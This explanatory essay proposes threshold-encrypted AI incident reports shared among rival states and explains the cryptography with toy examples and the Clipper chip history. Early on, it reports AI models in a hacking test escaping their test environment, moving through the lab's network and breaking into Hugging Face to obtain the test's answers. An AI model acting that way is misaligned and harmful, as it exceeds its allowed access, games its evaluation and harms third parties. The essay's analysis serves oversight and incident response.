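# Threshold decryption and emergency disclosure of sealed AI incident reports

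## Why rivals might seal AI incident reports

A sealed AI incident report would be an encrypted account of a serious AI failure that its author deposits with several other parties. Each party holds one piece of the decryption key and cannot read the report alone. If enough of them agree that an emergency calls for it, they can open the report together, even if the author no longer wants them to. Cryptographers call this technique threshold decryption, and some electronic voting systems already use it to count encrypted ballots. No government or company runs such a scheme for AI incidents.

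Rivals might build a system for sealed incident reports because the people who suffer the damage from an AI incident need details quickly, and many of those details would also help a competitor or a hostile state.

### The July 2026 breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the entire attack. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads to run the attacker's code on one of the company's machines. From there the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It had a log of more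 than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know whose model had carried them out.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced for the test. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped it through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied it with software packages. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

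More details came out slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the victim's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

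A full report on an event like this would contain very different kinds of material, which the table sorts by use. The entries in the two right-hand columns are inferences from what the companies published.

| Content of a full report | Use to a victim | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models did it, and what they were after | High: responders know whom to call and which data to check first | Low, apart from the embarrassment |
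| Ways in: the dataset flaws, the Artifactory flaw | High: engineers can close them | High until everyone has patched, then low |
| Accounts and credentials the models used | High: owners can revoke them | High until the owners do |
| Step-by-step log of the models' actions | High: it separates real damage from decoys | High: a worked example of a long automated attack |
| Abilities of the unreleased model, and the computing effort it spent | Low | High: a measure of the laboratory's lead |
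| The models' written reasoning during the test | Some: it bears on whether the thing will recur | High: a view of how the laboratory trains its models |
| Layout of the laboratory's network, and which controls failed | Low | High: a plan for breaking in |

The information in the first row is the least damaging to disclose, and it was what Hugging Face most lacked on 16 July. Flaws and credentials are dangerous to share for days or weeks, until somebody fixes them. The information in the last three rows stays sensitive for much longer and is of little help to the victim. It is useful mainly to whoever later has to judge what happened and how likely it is to happen again.

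### The US–China incident channel

OpenAI and Hugging Face could at least talk to each other, and soon did. If the test solutions had been stored on a server in Shenzhen, Chinese investigators would have spent those five days tracing a large automated break-in towards the United States, with nobody telling them it was a test gone wrong.

Washington and Beijing have begun to prepare for that kind of event. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the two sides kept chip export controls separate from the proposal and that Beijing had yet to say whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of that week. The ChinaTechNews.com article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two governments'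 announcements, which match almost word for word. In both, the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

The promise had little substance from the start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on details. Within days, President Trump said he did not want to govern the technology jointly with President Xi (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

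In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent repeated that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had made public who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

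Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but three reports of the meeting fill none of these gaps and give no news of the incident channel. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both men favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The firmest result, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an agreement that no major military operation should take place without a human involved. The two leaders expect to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

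Both governments have agreed that a channel should exist and that each may use it to warn the other, but they have not said publicly when a warning is due or how much it must contain.

Incident-reporting rules in the EU, California and China do not require the American and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, so an American or Chinese company that sells in Europe may have to report there. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and twenty-four hours to alert an appropriate authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China requires network operators to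 report serious cybersecurity incidents to its own authorities within hours.

### Telling, withholding and sealing

When a state or company has a serious incident, telling its rival everything gives the rival the best chance to repair the damage. Few will do this, because it also reveals the information in the lower half of the table.

A party that has an AI incident can keep quiet about it, which is easy and at first reveals nothing. But if a rival discovers the incident a year later and calls it an attack, any explanation will look as if it was written to get out of trouble.

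A government or company can also send a short warning openly and seal the rest. The author writes the full report while the logs are intact and the engineers still remember what they did, encrypts it, and gives copies to other parties, who record the date. The author can then neither change the text nor lose it. Most important, the others can read it without the author's help. Simpler methods don't allow this. For instance, an author could publish a digital fingerprint of the report, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. The fingerprint would later prove that the text existed on a certain day, but only if the author produced the text. By then, a government may have fallen, or a company may have gone bankrupt or hired better lawyers who advise against releasing it.

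The strongest motive for sealing reports is probably insurance against LaRoche's problem. A state that can point to an account it sealed before anyone accused it has better evidence of an accident than a state that starts explaining afterwards. Reciprocity is another motive, because a government that wants access to its rival's reports in a crisis will have to deposit its own.

Rivals also have real reasons not to seal reports. Each deposit creates a copy of a secret that its author no longer controls, and the rival can infer from its arrival alone that something went wrong. A state whose "incident" was deliberate has no reason to seal an honest report, though it might well seal a false one. Sealed reports also don't help a victim in the first hours. On 16 July, Hugging Face needed the open warning and could not have used a sealed report.

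Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this design, in which rival states jointly hold the means to open encrypted AI incident reports. The closest idea in the debate over the US–China channel came from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cited. He suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Sealed reports would include the sensitive information as well, but both sides could access it only under certain conditions.

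### How the lock works

Public-key encryption uses a *public key* to lock a message and a matching *private key* to unlock it, whereas an ordinary lock uses the same key for both. Because the public key can't unlock anything, its owner can publish it. Anyone can then seal a message that only the owner of the private key can read.

A toy example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Every calculation below keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

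1. The private key is a secret number, 7. The public key is 5⁷, which leaves 17.
2. To seal the message 9, the sender picks a random number, 3, and works out 5³, which leaves 10. The sender also works out 17³, which leaves 14. This 14 is a mask.
3. The sender multiplies the message by the mask: 9 × 14 = 126, which leaves 11. The sealed message is the pair (10, 11).
4. The owner of the private key computes 10⁷, which leaves 14, the same mask. Dividing by 14 here means multiplying by 5, because 14 × 5 = 70 leaves 1. So 11 × 5 = 55, which leaves 9.

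Anyone who knows the public key can find the 7 by trying successive powers of 5. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method lets an ordinary computer finish the search in a useful time. They also encrypt only a short random key this way, and use that key to encrypt the long report with a faster method.

Anyone who has the private key can read everything, so a scheme between rivals gives it to nobody. The key exists only as *n* pieces, or **key shares**, and each of the *n* **holders**, which may be states or institutions, keeps one. The **threshold** is the number *k* of holders who must act together. A group with fewer than *k* shares learns nothing about the report. When at least *k* holders consent, each uses its own share to compute a partial decryption, and the combined results reveal the text without anyone assembling the whole key. This is an improvement on many older forms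 of **key escrow**, the practice of leaving a key or its parts with third parties. The usual cautionary example is the US government's Clipper chip of 1993.

The state or company that writes and seals the report is the **depositor**. Each deposit has a short unencrypted **header** that identifies the type of report for the holders. An **opening** is the decryption of one such report, and the **trigger** is the event or decision that entitles the holders to carry it out. Decryption requires only *k* shares, so any *k* holders can open a report without a trigger, and preventing this depends on rules and the fear of discovery.

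Many hospitals let a doctor open a normally restricted patient record in an emergency. The doctor knows that the system will log the access and that someone will ask about it later. Hospital staff call this **break-glass access**, after the pane over a fire alarm. Opening a sealed incident report should likewise be possible when needed and hard to hide.

### Seven holders

The example used from here on has two rival states, A and B, that both develop advanced AI. Each names three holders, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, which might be a ministry, a regulator and a national laboratory. Both states also accept a seventh holder, N, which answers to neither of them. Each state's three holders form a **bloc**, because in a crisis they will probably do what their government wants, regardless of their charters.

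A company in State A discovers that one of its models has escaped from a test and entered a computer network in State B. A's government sends B a brief warning with the flaws to patch and the credentials to revoke. The company then writes down everything else, including what its unreleased model can do, seals it with the public key that all seven holders share, and sends each of them a copy. B has three shares, which are too few to decrypt the file. Whose help it needs depends first on *k*. If *k* is four, B's bloc needs only N to join it, but if *k* is five, it also needs a holder from A.

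## How a key is split so that any k of n holders can open a report

If *k* is four in the example of States A and B, any four of the seven holders must be able to open a report, but three must not be able to. Padlocks could do this in principle. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quoted a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Seven holders with a threshold of four would need 35 locks and 20 keys each.

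Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a curve instead of locks to split the key. George Blakley published a different method the same year, but most later systems build on Shamir's.

### Shamir's polynomial

It takes two points to determine a straight line, since infinitely many lines pass through a single point. It takes three to determine a parabola. In general, it takes *k* points to determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, a formula in which the highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. Shamir's scheme hides the secret as the curve's value at *x* = 0 and gives each holder a different point on the curve.

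A scheme with five holders and a threshold of three keeps the numbers small. Suppose the private key is 13. As in the toy lock of the previous section, every calculation keeps only a remainder, this time after division by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme, whom cryptographers call the dealer, picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and writes down

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

The dealer then works out one key share for each holder.

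| Holder | Value of f(x) | Key share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 10 + 2 = 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 + 20 + 8 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 + 30 + 18 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 + 40 + 32 = 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 + 50 + 50 = 113 | 11 |

Now suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 want the key back. They don't need to reconstruct the whole curve. It is enough to multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can calculate them without seeing a share:

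- Holder 1's weight is (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves 1. So the weight is 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4.
- Holder 3's weight is (1 × 5) / ((1 − 3) × (5 − 3)) = −5/4, which comes to 3.
- Holder 5's weight is (1 × 3) / ((1 − 5) × (3 − 5)) = 3/8, which comes to 11.

The sum is 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183. Dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 13, which is the private key. Any other three holders would get the same answer with different weights.

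Two holders cannot recover the key. If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can compute part of the sum, 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. They then know the key is 11 plus 11 times holder 5's share, reduced in the same way. If that share is 0, the key is 11; if it is 1, the key is 5; if it is 2, the key is 16. Each of the seventeen possible shares gives a different key. Since the dealer chose the curve at random, all seventeen keys are equally likely, and the two holders know no more than someone with no shares. Shamir proved that this holds for any *k* − 1 shares, however much computing power the holders have.

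Shamir was thinking of company cheques, but he wrote that such schemes suit "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which fairly describes the holders here. The method also tolerates lost shares. If a fire destroyed two of the five, the other three could still open a report.

### Why nobody should rebuild the key

Once holders 1, 3 and 5 have worked out the private key, 13, they can read every report sealed with the matching public key, past or future, not just the one they meant to open.

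For the cheques, Shamir proposed a machine that would combine three executives' shares, sign, and then destroy its temporary copy of the key. That is reasonable inside one company, but two rival states would have to agree on a machine that neither could have tampered with, and copying a key leaves no trace. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) examined how people use secret sharing in practice and found several similar promises that participants must be trusted to keep because the mathematics does not enforce them. For instance, the dealer has to delete the secret after splitting it, and nobody else can tell whether that happened.

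Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel raised the problem for public keys in *Threshold cryptosystems* (1990). They wrote that whoever collects the shares may keep the key, and that an organisation can't easily replace a public key that outsiders already use. They proposed having the holders decrypt separately and combining only the results.

### Opening a report without the key

The lock in the previous section was a small version of a system that Taher ElGamal published in 1985. To open a message, the owner of the private key raises the first number of the sealed pair to the power of that key, which produces the mask. Desmedt and Frankel's method relies on the school algebra rule that raising a number to the power *a* + *b* gives the same result as raising it to *a* and to *b* separately and multiplying the two results. The private key is a weighted sum of the shares, so each holder can do their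 part of the exponentiation alone.

In the same example, calculations with the shares still use remainders after division by 17. The encryption uses remainders after division by 103 and starts from the number 64.

1. The public key is 64¹³, which leaves 76.
2. A depositor wants to seal the number 30. The depositor picks a random exponent, 5, and computes 64⁵, which leaves 93. The mask is 76⁵, which leaves 23. Then 30 × 23 = 690, which leaves 72. The sealed pair is (93, 72).
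3. Holders 1, 3 and 5 agree to open it. Each raises 93 to the power of its own share. Holder 1 gets 93⁸, which leaves 81. Holder 3 gets 93¹⁰, which leaves 66. Holder 5 gets 93¹¹, which leaves 61. These are the partial decryptions.
4. Anyone who has all three can combine them, using the weights 4, 3 and 11 as exponents. 81⁴ leaves 34, 66³ leaves 23 and 61¹¹ leaves 100. Their product is 78,200, which leaves 23. That is the mask.
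5. Dividing by 23 means multiplying by 9, because 23 × 9 = 207 leaves 1. So 72 × 9 = 648, which leaves 30.

Nobody computed the private key, 13. With numbers of a realistic size, the partial decryption 81 wouldn't reveal holder 1's share either, for the same reason that the public key 76 wouldn't reveal the private key. The mask works only for this pair. If the depositor had picked 6 instead of 5, the mask would have been 100, and knowing the mask 23 from an earlier opening wouldn't have helped.

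64 works as the starting number because its powers repeat after 17 steps (64¹⁷ leaves a remainder of 1), so exponents follow the same arithmetic as the shares. Since 17 is prime, every division in the weights is possible. Half of the possible starting numbers have powers that repeat after an even number of steps, such as 102, and one can't divide by 8 in that arithmetic. Desmedt and Frankel first avoided this problem with a more exotic number system. A colleague, René Peralta, then pointed out that a suitable starting number would be enough.

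The holders also never have to talk to each other. Each can compute its value at any time and send it to a collector, which helps when some of the holders' governments are not in contact. The collector sees the decrypted result first, so the rules for opening a report have to specify who the collector is.

### A fresh key for every report

The number 30 in the example is too small to encode a report. Even with realistic numbers, this kind of encryption is slow and handles only a few dozen bytes at a time.

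So the depositor would use the two-step method from the previous section, which cryptographers call **hybrid encryption**. The depositor would encrypt the text, the logs and any attachments with a fast symmetric cipher, using a random key for this report alone, and would use the joint public key to encrypt only that short report key. The 30 stands for the report key. The holders' partial decryptions recover this key, which then decrypts the report.

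This limits the damage from an opening. If four holders open a report about a model that escaped from a test, they recover only that report's key. A second report that the same company deposited a month later has a different key. It also lets holders work with a number that fits on a sheet of paper, so they don't need to load a rival's files onto the machine where they keep their share.

Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, described nearly the same arrangement for wiretaps. Two people encrypt a conversation with a short-lived key and seal that key for a third party. Several servers share the third party's own key, and they release the short-lived key only if a court order covers the conversation.

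### Making the key without a dealer

In the scheme described so far, a dealer picks the private key and the curve. Desmedt and Frankel proposed that "the center can blow itself up" after handing out the shares, but a dealer who had kept a copy of the key could still read every report. State A would not accept a dealer from State B, and it is hard to think of a dealer both would trust for decades.

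Torben Pedersen, then at Aarhus University, removed the dealer. In the protocol of Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, every holder acts as a dealer for a secret of its own, and the private key is the sum of those secrets. Nobody ever adds them up. The toy key could have come about like this:

| Holder | Secret curve | Value sent to holder 1 | Public number |
|---|---|---|---|
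| 1 | 4 + 9x + 6x² | 2 (kept) | 64⁴ → 61 |
| 2 | 11 + 2x + 15x² | 11 | 64¹¹ → 14 |
| 3 | 7 + 16x + 3x² | 9 | 64⁷ → 34 |
| 4 | 15 + 5x + 8x² | 11 | 64¹⁵ → 30 |
| 5 | 10 + 12x + 4x² | 9 | 64¹⁰ → 100 |

Holder 1 adds up the values in the third column and gets 2 + 11 + 9 + 11 + 9 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 8, the same key share as before. The other holders add up the values they receive in the same way. The public numbers in the last column multiply to 76, the public key. The secrets 4, 11, 7, 15 and 10 would add up to 47, which leaves 13, but each holder knows only the secret it chose.

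A holder could send another holder a wrong value, by mistake or on purpose, and that would ruin a later attempt to open a report. Pedersen therefore had each holder publish 64 raised to each number in its curve. Holder 2's curve gives 14, 79 and 30. Holder 1 received an 11 from holder 2 and can check that 64¹¹ and 14 × 79 × 30 both leave a remainder of 14. A wrong value would fail this test, and holder 1 could object before anyone had sealed a report.

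A holder can also cheat by publishing last. Suppose holder 5 waits until the others have published 61, 14, 34 and 30, which multiply to 9. Holder 5 knows that 81 is 64⁶, so it publishes 9 to make the group's public key 9 × 9 = 81. It already knows the matching private key, 6. Pedersen prevented this by having the holders commit to their public numbers before anyone revealed one.

Some later designs left out that step. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, reviewed how electronic voting systems generate their keys and found that one of the few published election protocols that allow a free choice of threshold was insecure for this reason. The protocol relied on the test of the shares to catch a cheat. That works if at least *k* honest holders run the test, because a cheat who doesn't know the secret behind its public number cannot satisfy that many. With fewer honest holders, the cheat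 can make up values that pass.

Pedersen assumed that *n* is at least 2*k* − 1. In the example of States A and B, a threshold of four of seven just meets this condition. Five of seven looks safer but does not meet it. If B's three holders cheated together, the four honest holders would be one short of the threshold, and B could end up with a key that let it open every report alone. The holders can prevent this by committing first, as in Pedersen's original protocol, or by each proving that it knows the secrets behind its public numbers. ElectionGuard, Microsoft's election software, uses such proofs. Belenios, a French voting system, uses a slightly different proof, and Benaloh and colleagues proved that its version is safe for any threshold.

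Pedersen's protocol also has a subtler flaw. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that a few cheating participants can make some keys more likely than others. They designed a replacement that produces evenly random keys but requires more communication. They also found that the original is good enough for some uses, including one kind of digital signature. This bias is far less serious than B knowing the key, but rivals who will generate a key perhaps once in several years can probably accept the extra messages needed to avoid it.

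Katz writes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most key-generation protocols for holders who work in synchronized rounds still let a single corrupt participant either bias the key or stop the group from producing one. The second weakness is tolerable here because a state that sabotages key generation has in effect declined to join, and no one has deposited a report yet.

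### Catching a false partial decryption

Suppose holder 5 wants to keep the report closed without being seen to refuse, so it sends 79 instead of 61. The combined mask is then 8 instead of 23, and the report key is 9 instead of 30. The report stays unreadable, and the other two holders can't tell which of the three values was wrong, or whether the depositor had sealed meaningless data.

So each holder has to prove that it used its real share, without revealing it. The usual method comes from David Chaum and Torben Pedersen, and Shoup and Gennaro built it into their scheme. It needs a public check value for each holder, which is 64 raised to that holder's share. Anyone can compute these values from the numbers published at the key ceremony. Holder 1's share is 8, so its check value is 64⁸, which leaves 13. Holder 1 has to prove that the same exponent turns 64 into 13 and 93 into 81, its partial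 decryption.

1. Holder 1 picks a random number, 3, and publishes 64³, which leaves 9, and 93³, which leaves 30.
2. It receives a random challenge, say 2.
3. It answers with 3 + 8 × 2 = 19, which leaves 2 after division by 17.
4. Anyone can now make two comparisons. 64² leaves 79, and so does 9 × 13². 93² leaves 100, and so does 30 × 81².

If holder 1 had used a different share for the 81, at most one of the seventeen possible challenges would have let it pass both comparisons. In a real system, the number of possible challenges has more than seventy digits. The answer doesn't reveal the share, because the random number 3 disguises it. A holder must never reuse that random number, because two answers to different challenges would then be enough to work out the share.

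In practice, the holder computes the challenge itself, so nobody has to send one. It runs its published values through a hash function, the kind of program that produces digital fingerprints, and so can't choose a convenient challenge. The holder then attaches the proof to its partial decryption, and anyone can check the proof, even years later.

The group can now tell who sent a false value. It can discard that value and use another holder's instead, as long as *k* holders remain willing. Holder 5 can still refuse, but it can no longer disguise a refusal as a technical fault.

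### Altered copies of a sealed report

In ElGamal's system, anyone can disguise a sealed pair without knowing what is in it, which would be a serious weakness for sealed reports. The pair (93, 72) from the example shows how, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 103. Multiplying the first number by 64², which is 79, gives 34. Multiplying the second by 76², which is 8, gives 61. The new pair, (34, 61), has no number in common with the old one, but it seals the same report key, 30.

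An attacker in State B could use this to get the key to A's report. B receives a copy of A's deposit, as every holder does. It disguises the pair, deposits the result as its own report about a trivial fault, and a month later asks the holders to open it. Nobody sees a reason to object to a depositor opening its own report, so four holders send their partial decryptions, which B combines to get the key.

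Cryptographers call this a *chosen-ciphertext attack*. Das, Ren and Yang point out in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* that plain threshold ElGamal is not secure against it. Many ordinary encryption systems guard against it by decrypting first and then refusing to release anything that looks tampered with. Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro saw that this check comes too late when several holders share the work, because the partial decryptions are already out before anyone can look at the result, and one of the holders may be working for the attacker. Each holder therefore has to be able to spot an altered copy before using its share.

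In their scheme, the depositor therefore attaches a proof to every sealed pair. The depositor also raises a second public starting number to the fifth power and proves that the exponent is the same as in 64⁵. The proof works like the one for partial decryptions. Its challenge comes from a hash of everything in the deposit, including the masked key, so altering any part makes the proof invalid. The attacker would need a new proof for (34, 61), whose exponent is 7, the depositor's secret 5 plus the attacker's own 2. Without knowing the 5, the attacker can't compute the answer to the new challenge.

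Shoup and Gennaro also let the depositor add a *label*, a short public text that goes into the same hash. For incident reports, the label would be the header. Nobody could resubmit a report labelled "model escaped from a test" under the header "routine exercise", because the proof would fail. The label could also include a fingerprint of the long encrypted report, which would tie the text to its key. It can also name the party who should receive the decrypted report.

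The details of the proof matter. Chae Hoon Lim and Pil Joong Lee had already proposed in 1993 that holders should run a public check first, but other cryptographers broke both of their designs two years later. Several papers had also called a scheme secure if it used a simpler proof, in which the depositor shows only that it knows the exponent. Shoup and Gennaro found no attack on this simpler version, but they showed that the standard way of showing that such a scheme is secure fails, because the work involved can double with every extra message the attacker submits. Their own scheme adds the second starting number to avoid that problem, and needs only a little more computation.

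States that wanted to use such a scheme would have no finished standard to follow. The US standards agency NIST is still collecting proposals. NIST (2026) issued its first call for threshold schemes in January to build a public body of reference material, and its status page lists 24 preview talks for September and October. Public-key encryption is one of the categories.

### What the holders can't learn, and what they can do

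Fewer than *k* holders learn nothing about a sealed report. This is true unconditionally for Shamir's shares on their own, but once there is a public key, it depends on the assumption that nobody can solve the *discrete logarithm problem* (working backwards from a power to its exponent) or a few closely related problems.

That assumption looks less safe than it did a month ago. On 3 December 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a valid new discovery against encryption methods in current use but did not name the methods, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the American guidance on the discovery as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. Many modern versions of ElGamal use those curves. A sealed report would need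 quantum-resistant methods in any case because it may have to stay secret for decades. The holders would also have to renew their shares from time to time.

The proofs also make assumptions about the attacker. Shoup and Gennaro's proof covers an attacker who chooses which holders to corrupt before the key exists. An intelligence service would more likely watch all seven holders and later target whichever proved careless. The proof doesn't cover that case, though the scheme may still be secure against such an attacker. Das and colleagues have since published a modified version with a proof that does cover it, and it runs at a comparable speed. For the key ceremony, *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol with the same kind of proof, which takes three rounds of messages and requires most holders to be honest.

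No proof covers what *k* holders do together. A partial decryption is the same number whether the emergency is real or invented, and *k* holders can produce theirs in private. If they pool their shares instead of their partial decryptions, they can rebuild the whole key and read every report from then on without asking anybody. The key stays unassembled only if the holders follow the procedure, which the mathematics does not force them to do.

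Desmedt and Frankel wrote in their first paper that if the holders know each other, the temptation to collude "could be irresistible". They suggested giving the holders pseudonyms so that possible conspirators couldn't find one another. That might suit a large company, but in a scheme between states, an agreement would name the holders, and three of them would report to the same government.

The holders may also be less independent than they appear. Benaloh and colleagues found that people who hold key shares in real elections mostly press the buttons they are told to press, on machines that someone else has set up. In Franklin County, Idaho, a 2022 election used threshold encryption with ordinary citizens as holders. Their devices came with the software already installed, and afterwards went into safes that the election administrator controlled, along with thumb drives that held copies of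 the keys. Swiss Post runs four of the key-holding machines for Swiss online voting and puts a different operating system on each, but the expert teams in charge of them all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

Governments would guard their shares better than that. But they might all buy the same program from the same supplier, and a single hidden flaw could then expose seven shares as easily as one. Since the protocols are public, A, B and N could each write their own software and test it against the others' before anyone deposits a real report.

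## The Clipper chip and later key escrow

In the 1990s the US government built a system in which two institutions each held half of a key, and investigators needed both halves to listen to an encrypted telephone call. Its failure is a major reason many cryptographers distrust all key escrow. Some of its problems would also threaten sealed incident reports, while others arose because the government wanted to listen to people without their knowledge, on devices it hoped would become widespread.

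In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was already developing an encryption chip, quickly produced a version that let investigators decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to use this chip instead and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

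### Two components, two agencies

Each chip had its own 80-bit *unit key*, which never changed. The equipment that programmed the chips split this key into two components using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. In a four-bit example, the unit key might be 1011 and the first component a random 0110. The second component is 1101, because 0110 XOR 1101 gives 1011. For someone who has only the first component, all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely.

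This is a threshold scheme with two holders and a threshold of two. Either holder can block access, and if either loses its component, the key cannot be recovered.

Attorney General Janet Reno announced in February 1994 that NIST, part of the Commerce Department, would hold one key component and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division would hold the other (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*, 1994).

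*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes the elaborate procedures in place in June 1994. Denning had reviewed the system as an outside expert, and Smid managed the programme at NIST. Officers from both escrow agencies brought disks of random numbers to a secure room, where a workstation turned them into unit keys and a second machine wrote the keys onto about 120 chips an hour. If one officer had to step out, everyone left and locked the room.

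The workstation encrypted the components and saved four copies of each on floppy disks. Two officers from each agency took its copies back to the agency in numbered, tamper-evident packages. Two copies went to the main storage site and two to a backup site. The safes had double locks so that no officer could open one alone, and nobody was supposed to see a key.

However, the whole unit key existed inside the workstation, so the workstation was a dealer of the kind described in the previous section. The chip itself did not keep the two agencies' secrets separate. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) acknowledged that two-party control had not been an original design criterion and that it depended on administrative procedures.

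### How a wiretap worked

For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit *session key*. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained three things:

| Part of the access field | Length |
|---|---|
| The session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key | 80 bits |
| The chip's serial number | 32 bits |
| A checksum, which the receiving chip used to detect a wrong field | 16 bits |

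The chip encrypted all of this again with a *family key* shared by every chip. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

Suppose investigators were tapping a suspect who owned one of these telephones. According to Denning and Smid, they would have proceeded like this:

1. The investigators take a court order to the telephone company, which sends the suspect's calls to a monitoring site.
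2. If the calls seem to be encrypted, they run them through a special computer, the decrypt processor. It removes the outer layer of the access field with the family key and displays the chip's serial number.
3. They send the serial number to both escrow agencies with a certification. This names the people responsible, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, and the particular decrypt processor they will use. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
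4. At each agency, two officers open a safe, copy the encrypted component onto a new disk and log what they did. They then carry the disk to the monitoring site.
5. The officers check that the machine is the one in the certification, load their disks and type in the date on which the wiretap expires. The machine combines the components into the unit key, and the officers destroy the copies they brought.
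6. The unit key decrypts the session key of each call. One session key covers both directions, so the investigators hear both speakers.
7. When the wiretap ends, an investigator orders the machine to erase the unit key, and both agencies receive a confirmation. If none arrives, they alert the Department of Justice.

The last step matters because the unit key opened every call that went through the chip, including calls investigators had recorded before they had the key. Clipper's designers relied on erasure and paperwork to limit this access, whereas in the sealed-report scheme described in the previous section, each report has its own key and the holders never assemble the joint key.

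The release process was not fast. Denning and Smid gave a goal of two hours from certification to decryption, but only for a later, automated system. To meet that goal, the designers would have had to stop storing the key components on floppy disks in double-locked safes, and instead keep them on workstations at the two agencies and send them to the monitoring site electronically. By June 1994 the agencies had not yet released a component for a real wiretap.

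### The 16-bit checksum

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, an early plug-in computer card containing a chip related to Clipper and let him publish whatever he found. He wanted to know what stopped a user from encrypting with the strong cipher without sending a usable access field.

Very little prevented a sender from forging the 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze (1994) explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the receiving chip doesn't know the sender's unit key, so it can't tell whether the encrypted session key or even the serial number is genuine. It can check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string will pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

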